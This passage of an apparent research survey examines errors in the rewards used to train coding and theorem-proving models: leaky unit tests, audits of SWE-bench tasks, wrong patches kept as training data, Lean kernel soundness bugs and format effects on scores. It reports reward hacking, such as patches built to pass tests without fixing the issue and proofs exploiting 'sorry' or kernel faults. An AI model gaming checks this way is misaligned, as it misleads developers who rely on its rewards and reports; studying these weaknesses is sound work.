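Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of HumanEval's tests revealed the error. The researchers rewrote the reference solutions before using them to compute expected results, because otherwise the larger suite would have rejected correct programs.

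MBPP is a benchmark of 974 short problems written by crowd workers, and MBPP+ is an extended version with many more tests per problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models with each suite as the reward and reports averages of 3.1 and 105.4 tests per problem. The added tests also introduced errors. EvalPlus, the project that maintains MBPP+, cut it from 399 problems to 378 because some were broken. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) then identified issues with 57 more. On 28 of these, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it, which suggests that the expected results were wrong. On the other 29, programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. This can happen because the extended suite often leaves out the original tests. Zhang found no overlap between the two sets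 of tests on 313 of the 378 problems.

### Tests from real software projects

Dataset builders take larger tasks from the history of GitHub projects. Someone reports a problem in an "issue", and a developer answers with a pull request, a proposed change that usually contains a fix and tests. The policy is given the issue and the code from before the fix, and it writes a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests. To earn the reward, the patch must pass the fail-to-pass tests, which failed on the old code, and the pass-to-pass tests, which check features that already worked.

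Dataset builders commonly accept a task if the reference fix passes the tests and the old code fails them. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who trained the programming model DeepCoder-14B-Preview, found flawed or missing tests in popular collections, so they applied a similar rule and kept a competition problem only if its official solution passed. This confirms that at least one solution can earn the reward, but the three leap-year tests would also meet the rule. It doesn't require running the tests on plausible wrong solutions, or on right ones that differ from the reference.

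One reason to expect weak tests in pull requests is that the developer who writes them already has the fix, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE*. The tests therefore protect that fix against later damage and are not designed to rule out other, wrong fixes.

### How many tasks accept a different patch

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 such tasks, which software engineers screened for quality in 2024. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models try to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the problem properly. Rajan ran each patch through the task's tests, then looked for inputs on which an accepted patch and the reference fix gave different results.

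With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs. For the higher figure, Rajan showed the attacker 30 lines of the reference fix, which a policy in training wouldn't see. Without those lines, the rate was 32.0%.

A patch that behaves differently may still be a valid fix. When a person read the first attacker's patches, only 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had a passing patch that the reader considered a hack. Only 4 tasks (8.2%) remain if the difference must appear on an input that the issue mentions. Nobody read the stronger attacker's 179 differing patches in the same way. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so none of these rates is a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark.

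Other papers still cite a rate of 28.5%, which comes from the study's first version, dated June 2026. That version counted 14 tasks, but on three of them the only accepted patches amounted to the reference fix. Rajan removed those three in a later version. Zhang's July paper gives the range as 25–28.5%. The lower figure, 4 of 16 tasks from the training collection R2E-Gym, also includes a task on which both accepted patches did what the reference fix does, according to the attacker's own descriptions.

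It is harder to tell how much weak tests raise the scores of ordinary models. Rajan's first version compared 134 benchmark submissions and found that models passed the flagged tasks 14.1 points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Without the three mistaken flags, the gap was 7.6 points. The flags from Claude Sonnet 5.5 give a gap of 28.6 points. But the attacker passed only 32 tasks in that run, by any means, and those 32 show nearly the same gap, 27.1 points. Most of the effect may come from some tasks being easy to pass.

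The November 2026 version of the study includes DeepSWE 1.1, a newer benchmark, where attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Among 1,344 passing patches that five of the benchmark's highest-scoring models submitted in earnest, the study confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. These rates have different denominators, but they suggest that models submit far fewer wrong patches than the tests would accept. The 0.9% figure also depends on the rule for calling a patch wrong. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined, using different models and a different rule.

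### Passing patches kept as training data

Developers also save successful attempts and train models to imitate them, so a false positive becomes training data for the next model. Rajan checked two public collections of such attempts, made with the training tasks of SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, in which all of the patches had passed their tests.

| Source of the attempts | Behaves differently from the reference fix | Judged wrong |
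|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 16.7% | 5.4% |

The number of patches that reviewers judged wrong was only about a third of the number that behaved differently. A difference can be harmless if the issue doesn't specify what should happen for that input. In the leap-year task, for example, two correct functions might treat the year −4 differently.

Claude models made all of these judgements. After a second pass, the study had confirmed 324 wrong fixes (6.5%) among the 5,016 SWE-smith attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. For 290 of them, the study has a test that the reference fix passes and the patch fails. The test proves that the patch behaves differently, but a model still decided that the difference mattered. Rajan treats the counts as lower bounds because the search could miss wrong behaviour. That holds only if the models rarely judged a valid fix to be wrong,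 which nobody has checked by hand.

The rate was lower in a newer collection, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, where the models judged 9 of 384 rewarded patches to be wrong (2.3%). Two of the nine passed because the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue could get full reward on those tasks.

### Right patches that fail

A test is too narrow if it requires a particular implementation that the task doesn't mention. For example, a fourth leap-year test that called a helper function named is_century would reject every correct solution without a helper of that name. A test is too wide if it checks for behaviour the task doesn't ask for, such as reporting an error when the function receives the text "2024" instead of a number.

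OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in at least 82 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the tasks and too wide in 18.8%, and 5.1% had other problems.

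One of the narrow cases comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to add type hints to diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original developer chose to create but the issue doesn't mention, so many valid solutions fail before any test of their behaviour runs. A wide case comes from the algebra library SymPy. The original pull request fixed three separate problems with a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed.

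OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and bad tests are one cause of failure, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole. Even if the other 362 tasks were flawless, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. That is a lot, given that three experts had reviewed every task to remove this kind of flaw.

Tests that are too narrow can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue didn't specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1, which it had evidently learned from the project's later documentation. A programmer who knew only the issue and the old code would have had to guess the parameter.

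OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The reviewers looked closely only at tasks the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any flaws in the others.

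"Broken" tasks include those that can fail a correct program, because the tests are too strict or the instructions are misleading or leave out requirements, and those whose tests check too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. A model can still pass a broken task. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

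### From benchmarks to training sets

HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE are benchmarks for measuring models, so an error in their tests distorts a score but normally doesn't affect the model. SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE are collections of training tasks, where an error produces a wrong reward or a bad example. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers drew reinforcement learning tasks from a pool that included all five collections, and separately assessed whether the issue was clear and whether the tests were adequate.

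Many benchmarks and training sets pair issues with tests from pull requests and use the same admission rule, so the same kinds of error should occur in both. The error rates are much less transferable. OpenAI chose hard tasks for its first audit, and Rajan's attackers were looking for weaknesses, both of which would raise the measured rates. But experts had screened SWE-bench Verified, which would lower them, and most training tasks get only automatic checks.

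Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured both errors directly in SWE-Gym. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared every check in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue. If either model flagged a check that might reject correct patches, both wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed if the tests rejected such a fix and at least one model judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) were flawed in this way.

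About half of these verdicts involved behaviour that the issue hadn't asked for. Others involved function names or exact wording that the issue hadn't given. For example, one issue in the data library pandas asks for a warning about an outdated feature but doesn't supply the text, and the tests require the original developer's exact sentence. In one group of eight rollouts, every patch added a warning. Only the two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four of the other six failed only because their wording differed.

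The 55% may be somewhat high. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspect checks without seeing the models' verdicts. On 33, they agreed that neither the issue nor the existing code settled what the test required. On the other 12, at least one researcher thought a careful programmer could have known.

In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it solved sometimes. This supports the suspicion that OpenAI's 59.4% is due in large part to the choice of tasks. A pass rate of zero, which some developers take as a sign of difficulty, more often meant a bad test in this collection.

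To measure false positives, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct passing patches by the same Qwen model, on tasks kept after the first audit. They counted a patch as wrong only if both language models rejected it and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this rule, 26.1% were wrong. One pandas patch ignored an option that the caller could set. Another 37.3% remained undecided, and incomplete fixes that broke nothing didn't count as wrong. When the two researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

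The rate is much higher than the 6.9% that Rajan found for SWE-smith, although both studies examined patches that had passed the tests. The studies used different tasks, different models to write the patches and different rules for confirming an error, so neither figure is a general error rate for unit tests. Zhang and colleagues also counted each distinct patch once, however often the model had produced it.

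*Arctic-SWE* covers more tasks, with 17,861 candidates from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE that had all passed the usual admission rule. An agent based on the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8 wrote wrong but plausible patches and ran them through the same scoring program used in training. On 5,351 tasks (30.0%), such a patch earned the full reward. The agent rejected another 4,028 because the tests were too strict or checked something other than the issue, and 926 because the reference fix didn't solve the problem described. The *Arctic-SWE* team kept 1,233 tasks after the agent rewrote the issue to state what the tests required. The final training set included 6,267 tasks (35%) with their original wording.

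## What does a proof kernel such as Lean's guarantee?

Unit tests try a program on a few inputs, so a leap-year function can pass its tests and still get 1900 wrong. A formal proof can cover every year. Lean is a language for writing theorems and formal proofs, and its kernel is the part of the software that checks whether a proof is valid. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

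If the kernel works correctly, an accepted proof establishes its formal statement. A reward can still be wrong if the statement doesn't express the intended problem, the surrounding software reports a success that the kernel never confirmed, or the kernel has a bug.

### A theorem of two lines

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
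```

The first line is the formal statement that, for any propositions A and B, if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold. The second line is the proof term. Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a value of that type, much as other languages treat whole numbers as values of a type. Here h stands for a proof of A ∧ B. It is a pair, so h.left is a proof of A and h.right is a proof of B. The angle brackets put these two proofs into a new pair in the opposite order.

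To check the proof, the kernel works out the type of the term. The new pair has type B ∧ A, so the function that turns h into this pair has type A ∧ B → B ∧ A. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a policy wrote ⟨h.left, h.right⟩ instead, the pair would have type A ∧ B and the kernel would reject the proof. Long proofs need many more of these steps, but the kernel only has to follow fixed rules, not find a proof.

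People and models usually write tactics, which are commands that build a proof term. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves one theorem in three ways, with a series of small tactics, with a term, and with a single automatic tactic called grind. The kernel checks the finished term in each case, so a faulty tactic should lead to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

### Axioms and missing proofs

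An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses no more than three. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, and the axiom of choice lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. If a file declares an axiom that states the target theorem, a policy can "prove" the theorem by citing that axiom. A well-designed checker therefore lists the axioms behind each proof and rejects the proof if the developer hasn't permitted all of them.

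In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and benchmark authors put it where the policy's proof should go. Lean gives a warning but still accepts the theorem, so later code can cite it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) warns that a model trained by reinforcement learning could exploit this by citing the unproved theorem. The paper recommends the keyword "proof_wanted" instead, which states a theorem without letting later code use it.

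They also advise developers to forbid or restrict native_decide, a tactic that accepts the result of running compiled code. A proof that uses it depends on the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of False. False is a proposition that has no valid proof, and anyone who can prove it can prove any statement.

### Rewarding accepted proofs

A developer can give a reward of 1 for a proof the kernel accepts and 0 for anything else, and GRPO then works as it does for maths answers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, both from 2025, learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's model learned to break a theorem into smaller goals.

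Two valid proofs can look different and both earn the reward, so the notation problems of answer matchers mostly disappear. Some false negatives remain, because a valid proof may exceed the time limit or use a name that has changed in a newer version of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

Models now write proofs far too long for anyone to read. Hales's example is Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026. A model produced its 13 million lines in 11 days. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has roughly 500,000 lines. People have to rely on the kernel to check the longer proof, but they can still read the statement of the theorem.

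### When the statement differs from the problem

By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version that looks right but lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

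Subtraction causes similar trouble. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, and the natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. "2 − 3 = 0" is therefore a theorem about Lean's natural numbers, and the kernel correctly accepts a proof of it. The mistake is using natural numbers for a problem that needs integers.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this mistake in a problem from FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 statements. The problem defines M as the numbers of the form a² + 1 and N as the numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. It asks how the two sets are related. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}. M is {2, 5, 10, …}, so N contains all of M and also the number 1. In Lean's natural numbers, b² − 4b becomes 0 whenever it should be negative:

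| b | b² − 4b + 5 with integers | b² − 4b + 5 with Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

M contains 2, but Lean's version of N doesn't. The formal statement that N contains M is therefore false, so every rollout on this task would fail.

Other mistakes make a task too easy. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but one Lean version in the benchmark miniF2F leaves out the equality cases. A problem in CombiBench concerned an infinite word whose shortest period is N letters. Its Lean version required that no natural number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 letters never changes it, so the condition was impossible. A theorem with an impossible condition is true whatever it concludes, so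 this one was trivial to prove. The benchmark has since corrected it.

Omitting part of a theorem's conclusion makes it easier to prove, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues say omissions typically do. But a theorem with fewer conditions covers more cases and may be false. Another CombiBench problem asked for a proof that the midpoints between 997 points in a plane include at least 1,991 different points. The first Lean version didn't require the original points to be distinct, and if they all coincide there is only one midpoint.

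Telling which omissions matter takes mathematical knowledge. The paper's main example of a missing condition is an algebra exercise whose Lean version doesn't require a vector space to be finite-dimensional. The paper calls this condition essential, but the theorem also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms.

A Lean file may also prove a different result from the one in the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena found about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem.

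### Why 4,833 findings are not 4,833 errors

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for likely mistakes. When a program finds a subtraction of natural numbers, for example, it uses Lean to try to prove that the result can't fall below zero, and reports the subtraction only if the proof fails. They ran the programs on five benchmarks and their forks, 13 versions in total, and got 4,833 findings. For 398 of these (399 in one passage of the paper), they have mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem.

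The number of findings equals 47% of the 10,318 problems in the 13 versions, but the share of problems shown to be faulty is smaller. Seven of the versions are forms of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements in a different arrangement, which adds the same 74 findings twice. One statement can also produce several findings. Many findings are false alarms, because the programs may miss a condition that rules out the fault. When the researchers had a language model review the warnings for the benchmark ProverBench, the number fell from 427 to 277 without losing any confirmed fault.

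The programs also miss faults. They don't compare a statement with the original question, so they can't detect that it leaves out half of the question. The 398 certified findings aren't an error rate. Half of them appear to come from 199 uses of an axiom or "sorry" in ProverBench alone.

The researchers also had language models compare statements with the original problems. On a test set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Newer models may do better, though someone would still have to judge the disputed cases.

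To measure the effect on scores, the team corrected 20 statements that had certified faults. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 went from solving none of them to solving 3, and Kimina-Prover went from none to 2. Correcting statements that were too weak instead lowered the provers' scores on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects on the total score may partly cancel out.

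### The software around the kernel

A kernel can reject only the proofs that reach it. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a tactic called "apply?", which searches the library for a useful fact, could leave a hidden "sorry" in an unfinished proof. Combined with another error, this made Lean drop the theorem before the kernel checked it, without the usual warning. A training program that counted a proof as correct when Lean gave no error message would have given it the full reward.

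Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such proofs among those reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. One was for a miniF2F problem. The other two, from the 7-billion-parameter model, were for problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. Both Putnam proofs triggered the fault in the same way, as we would expect if training had rewarded the pattern, but three proofs are too few to show that it did. The kernel made no mistake here, because it never checked these proofs.

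Lean's developers offer a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Whoever sets the task supplies a challenge file containing the correct statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and the policy supplies a solution. Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly the same statement and uses only permitted axioms. It also has the kernel check the proof separately from any code in the solution. A policy therefore can't earn the reward by proving an easier theorem with the same name.

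The audit lists the "apply?" fault among the problems that comparator doesn't solve. This is doubtful, because a theorem that Lean had dropped should be missing from the solution, so the comparison with the challenge should fail. Comparator can't help if the challenge itself is wrong.

Faults in the surrounding software can have little to do with mathematics. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean 4.33.1 marking a short, nonsensical "proof" of the theorem as correct, and traced the fault to a function that cuts pieces out of a text. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers fixed it in a test release of version 4.34.0.

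### The kernel faults of 2026

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two faults that could make the kernel accept a proof of False. Both required a metaprogram, which is code that Lean runs while processing a file. Patrick Hulin found one of the faults with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious metaprogram could exploit that fault only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator was not affected because it runs metaprograms and the kernel in separate processes.

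The other fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that contained no "sorry". The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. The kernel accepted the disproof, but it was invalid.

De Moura, who created Lean, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean lets users define new types in terms of others, and for some nested definitions the kernel builds an auxiliary type. While building it, the kernel dropped certain parameters without checking them, so a badly typed term could go unnoticed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later. De Moura calls the fault an implementation bug, not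 a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug could be exploited even against comparator.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another language, Rust. Nanoda checked the parameters that the official kernel had skipped, but it had a separate bug, and the disproof was built to exploit both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

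More faults became known in August, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI found some of them using the company's internal models.

| Fixed in | Fault | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Some definitions could contain undeclared variables | Comparator |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | The kernel skipped a check on parameters of nested types | An up-to-date nanoda |
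| 4.33.1 (21 August) | The kernel could misjudge whether a term was a proposition | Probably lean4lean, another independent kernel, but not nanoda |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | A verdict could depend on the order of earlier comparisons | Nanoda |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | An overflowing counter could corrupt memory on large machines | Nanoda |

### How much a second kernel adds

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that independent checkers have achieved little for the effort they require. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found several further mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. These cases show that a second kernel can reject proofs that the first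 accepts, but they came from a deliberate search for bugs, so they don't show nanoda exposing a false theorem that people had believed.

A second kernel helps less if it has the same mistakes as the first. Lean4lean had the same fault with nested types as the official kernel because that part of its design was copied from the official one. Mario Carneiro, who wrote Lean4lean, is also working on a proof that it is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already uncovered one soundness bug, but the proof didn't yet cover the part with the Collatz fault.

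Joachim Breitner took a more direct approach with con-leche, a kernel that comes with its own proof of correctness. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so its method can't accept a proof of False if set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The guarantee is somewhat circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A compiler bug could also still affect the finished program. Breitner therefore also used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A single command in Lean 4.35.0 and later runs the official kernel and all four alternatives.

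It is unclear how much these faults matter in training. A policy is unlikely to trigger them by accident, because they require specially written metaprograms. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's "apply?" proofs might count as a counterexample, although that fault lay outside the kernel and a model could have run into it by chance. De Moura rejects simply banning metaprograms, because an attacker could tamper with compiled files instead, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs however they reach it.

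### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These tools had a demanding test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

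Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. The export is plain data, so any malicious code in the source files could not interfere with the later checks. The communities then wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the proof.

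Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that on the first day all 175,187 files compiled without errors and the proof used only the three usual axioms. Sutherland compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function. Nanoda took about 28 minutes to accept the proof on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over 3 minutes on 64.

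Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on a correct proof because they didn't support one of the types it used. A training program that counts a missing verdict as a failure would have given the proof a reward of 0.

Judging whether Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis took people who knew both Lean and number theory, because the software could not do it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year before the proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The "+ 1" is there because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and the excluded points should start at −2. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics but must be given one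 in Lean.

Most statements are longer and have had fewer expert readers. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and reports not having met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. Xena considers Axiom's successful proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false. This reasoning is much weaker for ordinary training tasks, where a proof may succeed because the statement is too easy.

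## How much of a measured gain comes from learning the expected format?

A model that has found a correct proof gets no reward if it can't write the proof in valid Lean. Ordinary maths tasks have a milder format requirement, because an answer matcher has to find the model's answer before comparing it with the answer key. A model can therefore raise its score by learning where to put its answers, without solving any more problems.

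### What format checkers test

Most format checkers are short scripts, such as DeepSeek-R1's, which looked for a pair of tags around the reasoning. Other developers require a final answer in a box, and a simple script accepts any box that isn't empty. DeepSeek also added a language rule because R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese. The reward was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, so 180 English words out of 200 would earn 0.9. This rule lowered accuracy slightly, which the developers accepted because it made the reasoning more readable.

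In the instruction-following half of *Tulu 3*'s training set, following the format is the task. If an instruction sets a limit of 50 words, a script counts the words, and a model that stays within the limit earns the same reward as for a correct maths answer. The script checks only the limit, so a model asked to explain photosynthesis in at most 50 words could answer "Plants" and pass. A higher score therefore shows that the model has become better at obeying limits, which may be just what the developer wanted. On maths problems, however, a model can score higher by learning to put its answers in a box, without becoming better at mathematics.

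When models train on the REASONING GYM library, the reward rises sharply at the start. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of this rise to the library's small format bonus, which they leave out of their test results. Format can still affect those results if the answer checker misses answers that the model puts in the wrong place. After training on the library's maths tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH but only 0.5 on GSM8K. The GSM8K prompt included eight worked examples, which show a model how to present an answer, while the MATH prompt had none. Format may explain part of the difference, though the model also had more room to improve on MATH.

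### How a model can solve a problem and score zero

Suppose a model solves a problem in 80% of its attempts but boxes its answer in 5%, and the matcher checks only boxed answers. If boxing is unrelated to correctness, the measured accuracy is 0.80 × 0.05, or 4%. If training raises the boxing rate to 95%, the measured accuracy rises to 76%, although the model still solves the problem in 80% of its attempts.

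Models trained with GRPO quickly learn to box their answers. If six of eight rollouts are right but only one of the six has a box, the update favours that rollout and penalises the other five along with the wrong ones. If none of the eight has a box, the policy learns nothing from them. A separate format reward helps because a boxed answer then scores higher than unboxed answers in its group, even if it is wrong. Once every rollout has a box, they all get the same bonus, so it no longer affects the advantages.

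### Imitation and reinforcement in the counterexample study

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* makes it possible to separate some of these effects. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 1,000 counterexamples to false theorems, then continued with reinforcement learning. They tested the model at each stage:

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
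|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 13% | 55% | 65% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 83% | 82% | 88% |
| Counterexample task: correct format | 45% | 100% | 97–98% |
| Counterexample task: solved | 30% | 35% | 50% |

The paper attributes the 13% largely to the untrained model's failure to follow the answer template. Imitation added 42 points on MATH-500, though the training data contained no problems from that benchmark. The model may simply have learned to stop and commit to an answer. When the researchers asked the untrained model whether theorems were true, it ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict on 62% of them.

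Reinforcement added another 10 points on MATH-500. It also added about 6 points on GSM8K, where imitation didn't help. The GSM8K gain is better evidence that reinforcement improved the model's mathematics, because the untrained model already presented its answers properly on that benchmark.

On the counterexample task, imitation taught the model the format but raised the success rate by only 5 points, which could be due to chance. Reinforcement then added 15 points with almost no change in format. Some of this gain may still come from better notation, since the share of outputs that the program could parse rose from 82% to about 95%. The success rate was the same whether or not the reward included a format bonus of 0.10, so the bonus apparently made little difference once imitation had taught the format.

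Most of the 52-point gain on MATH-500 came from imitation training, which did not change the GSM8K score. The smaller gains from reinforcement learning are therefore better evidence that practice with counterexamples improves general mathematical reasoning, although the paper cites the whole gain for that claim.

### Scoring the same outputs twice

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the effect of format without training any models. Lyu gave multiple-choice questions from three general benchmarks to released models that had been trained on mathematics with RLVR, and to their base models. The outputs were first scored with answer extractors copied from public code, most of which look for a boxed answer before anything else. Lyu then scored the same outputs with a new extractor that also accepts an answer stated in the text, such as "The correct answer is B".

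Four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models showed an average gain of 22.5 points from training when scored with the public extractors, and 4.0 points when scored with Lyu's extractor, so 82% of the reported gain came from format. The format share was 77% when language models, rather than Lyu's extractor, read the responses. Among outputs with a readable answer, 58.3% of those from the trained models contained a box, compared with 26.6% of those from the base models.

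The choice of extractor can turn a measured gain into a loss. On one set of answers to 500 school science questions, the gain was 30.6 points with extractors that read only boxes, 9.8 with Lyu's extractor, and 1.0 with one that also picks up letters from the text. With an extractor that expects a line beginning "Answer:", there was a loss of 1.8 points.

The 82% doesn't apply to every model or test. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base models and the trained ones boxed nearly all their readable answers, so almost none of the gain was due to format. The share was only about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks they weren't written for, so the 82% isn't an estimate for published scores. Lyu also cites a 2026 study by Chang, Zhang and Wu, who found that format explained most of the gain on mathematics in their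 training runs. The share evidently depends on the model, the prompt and the extractor.

### Training with random rewards

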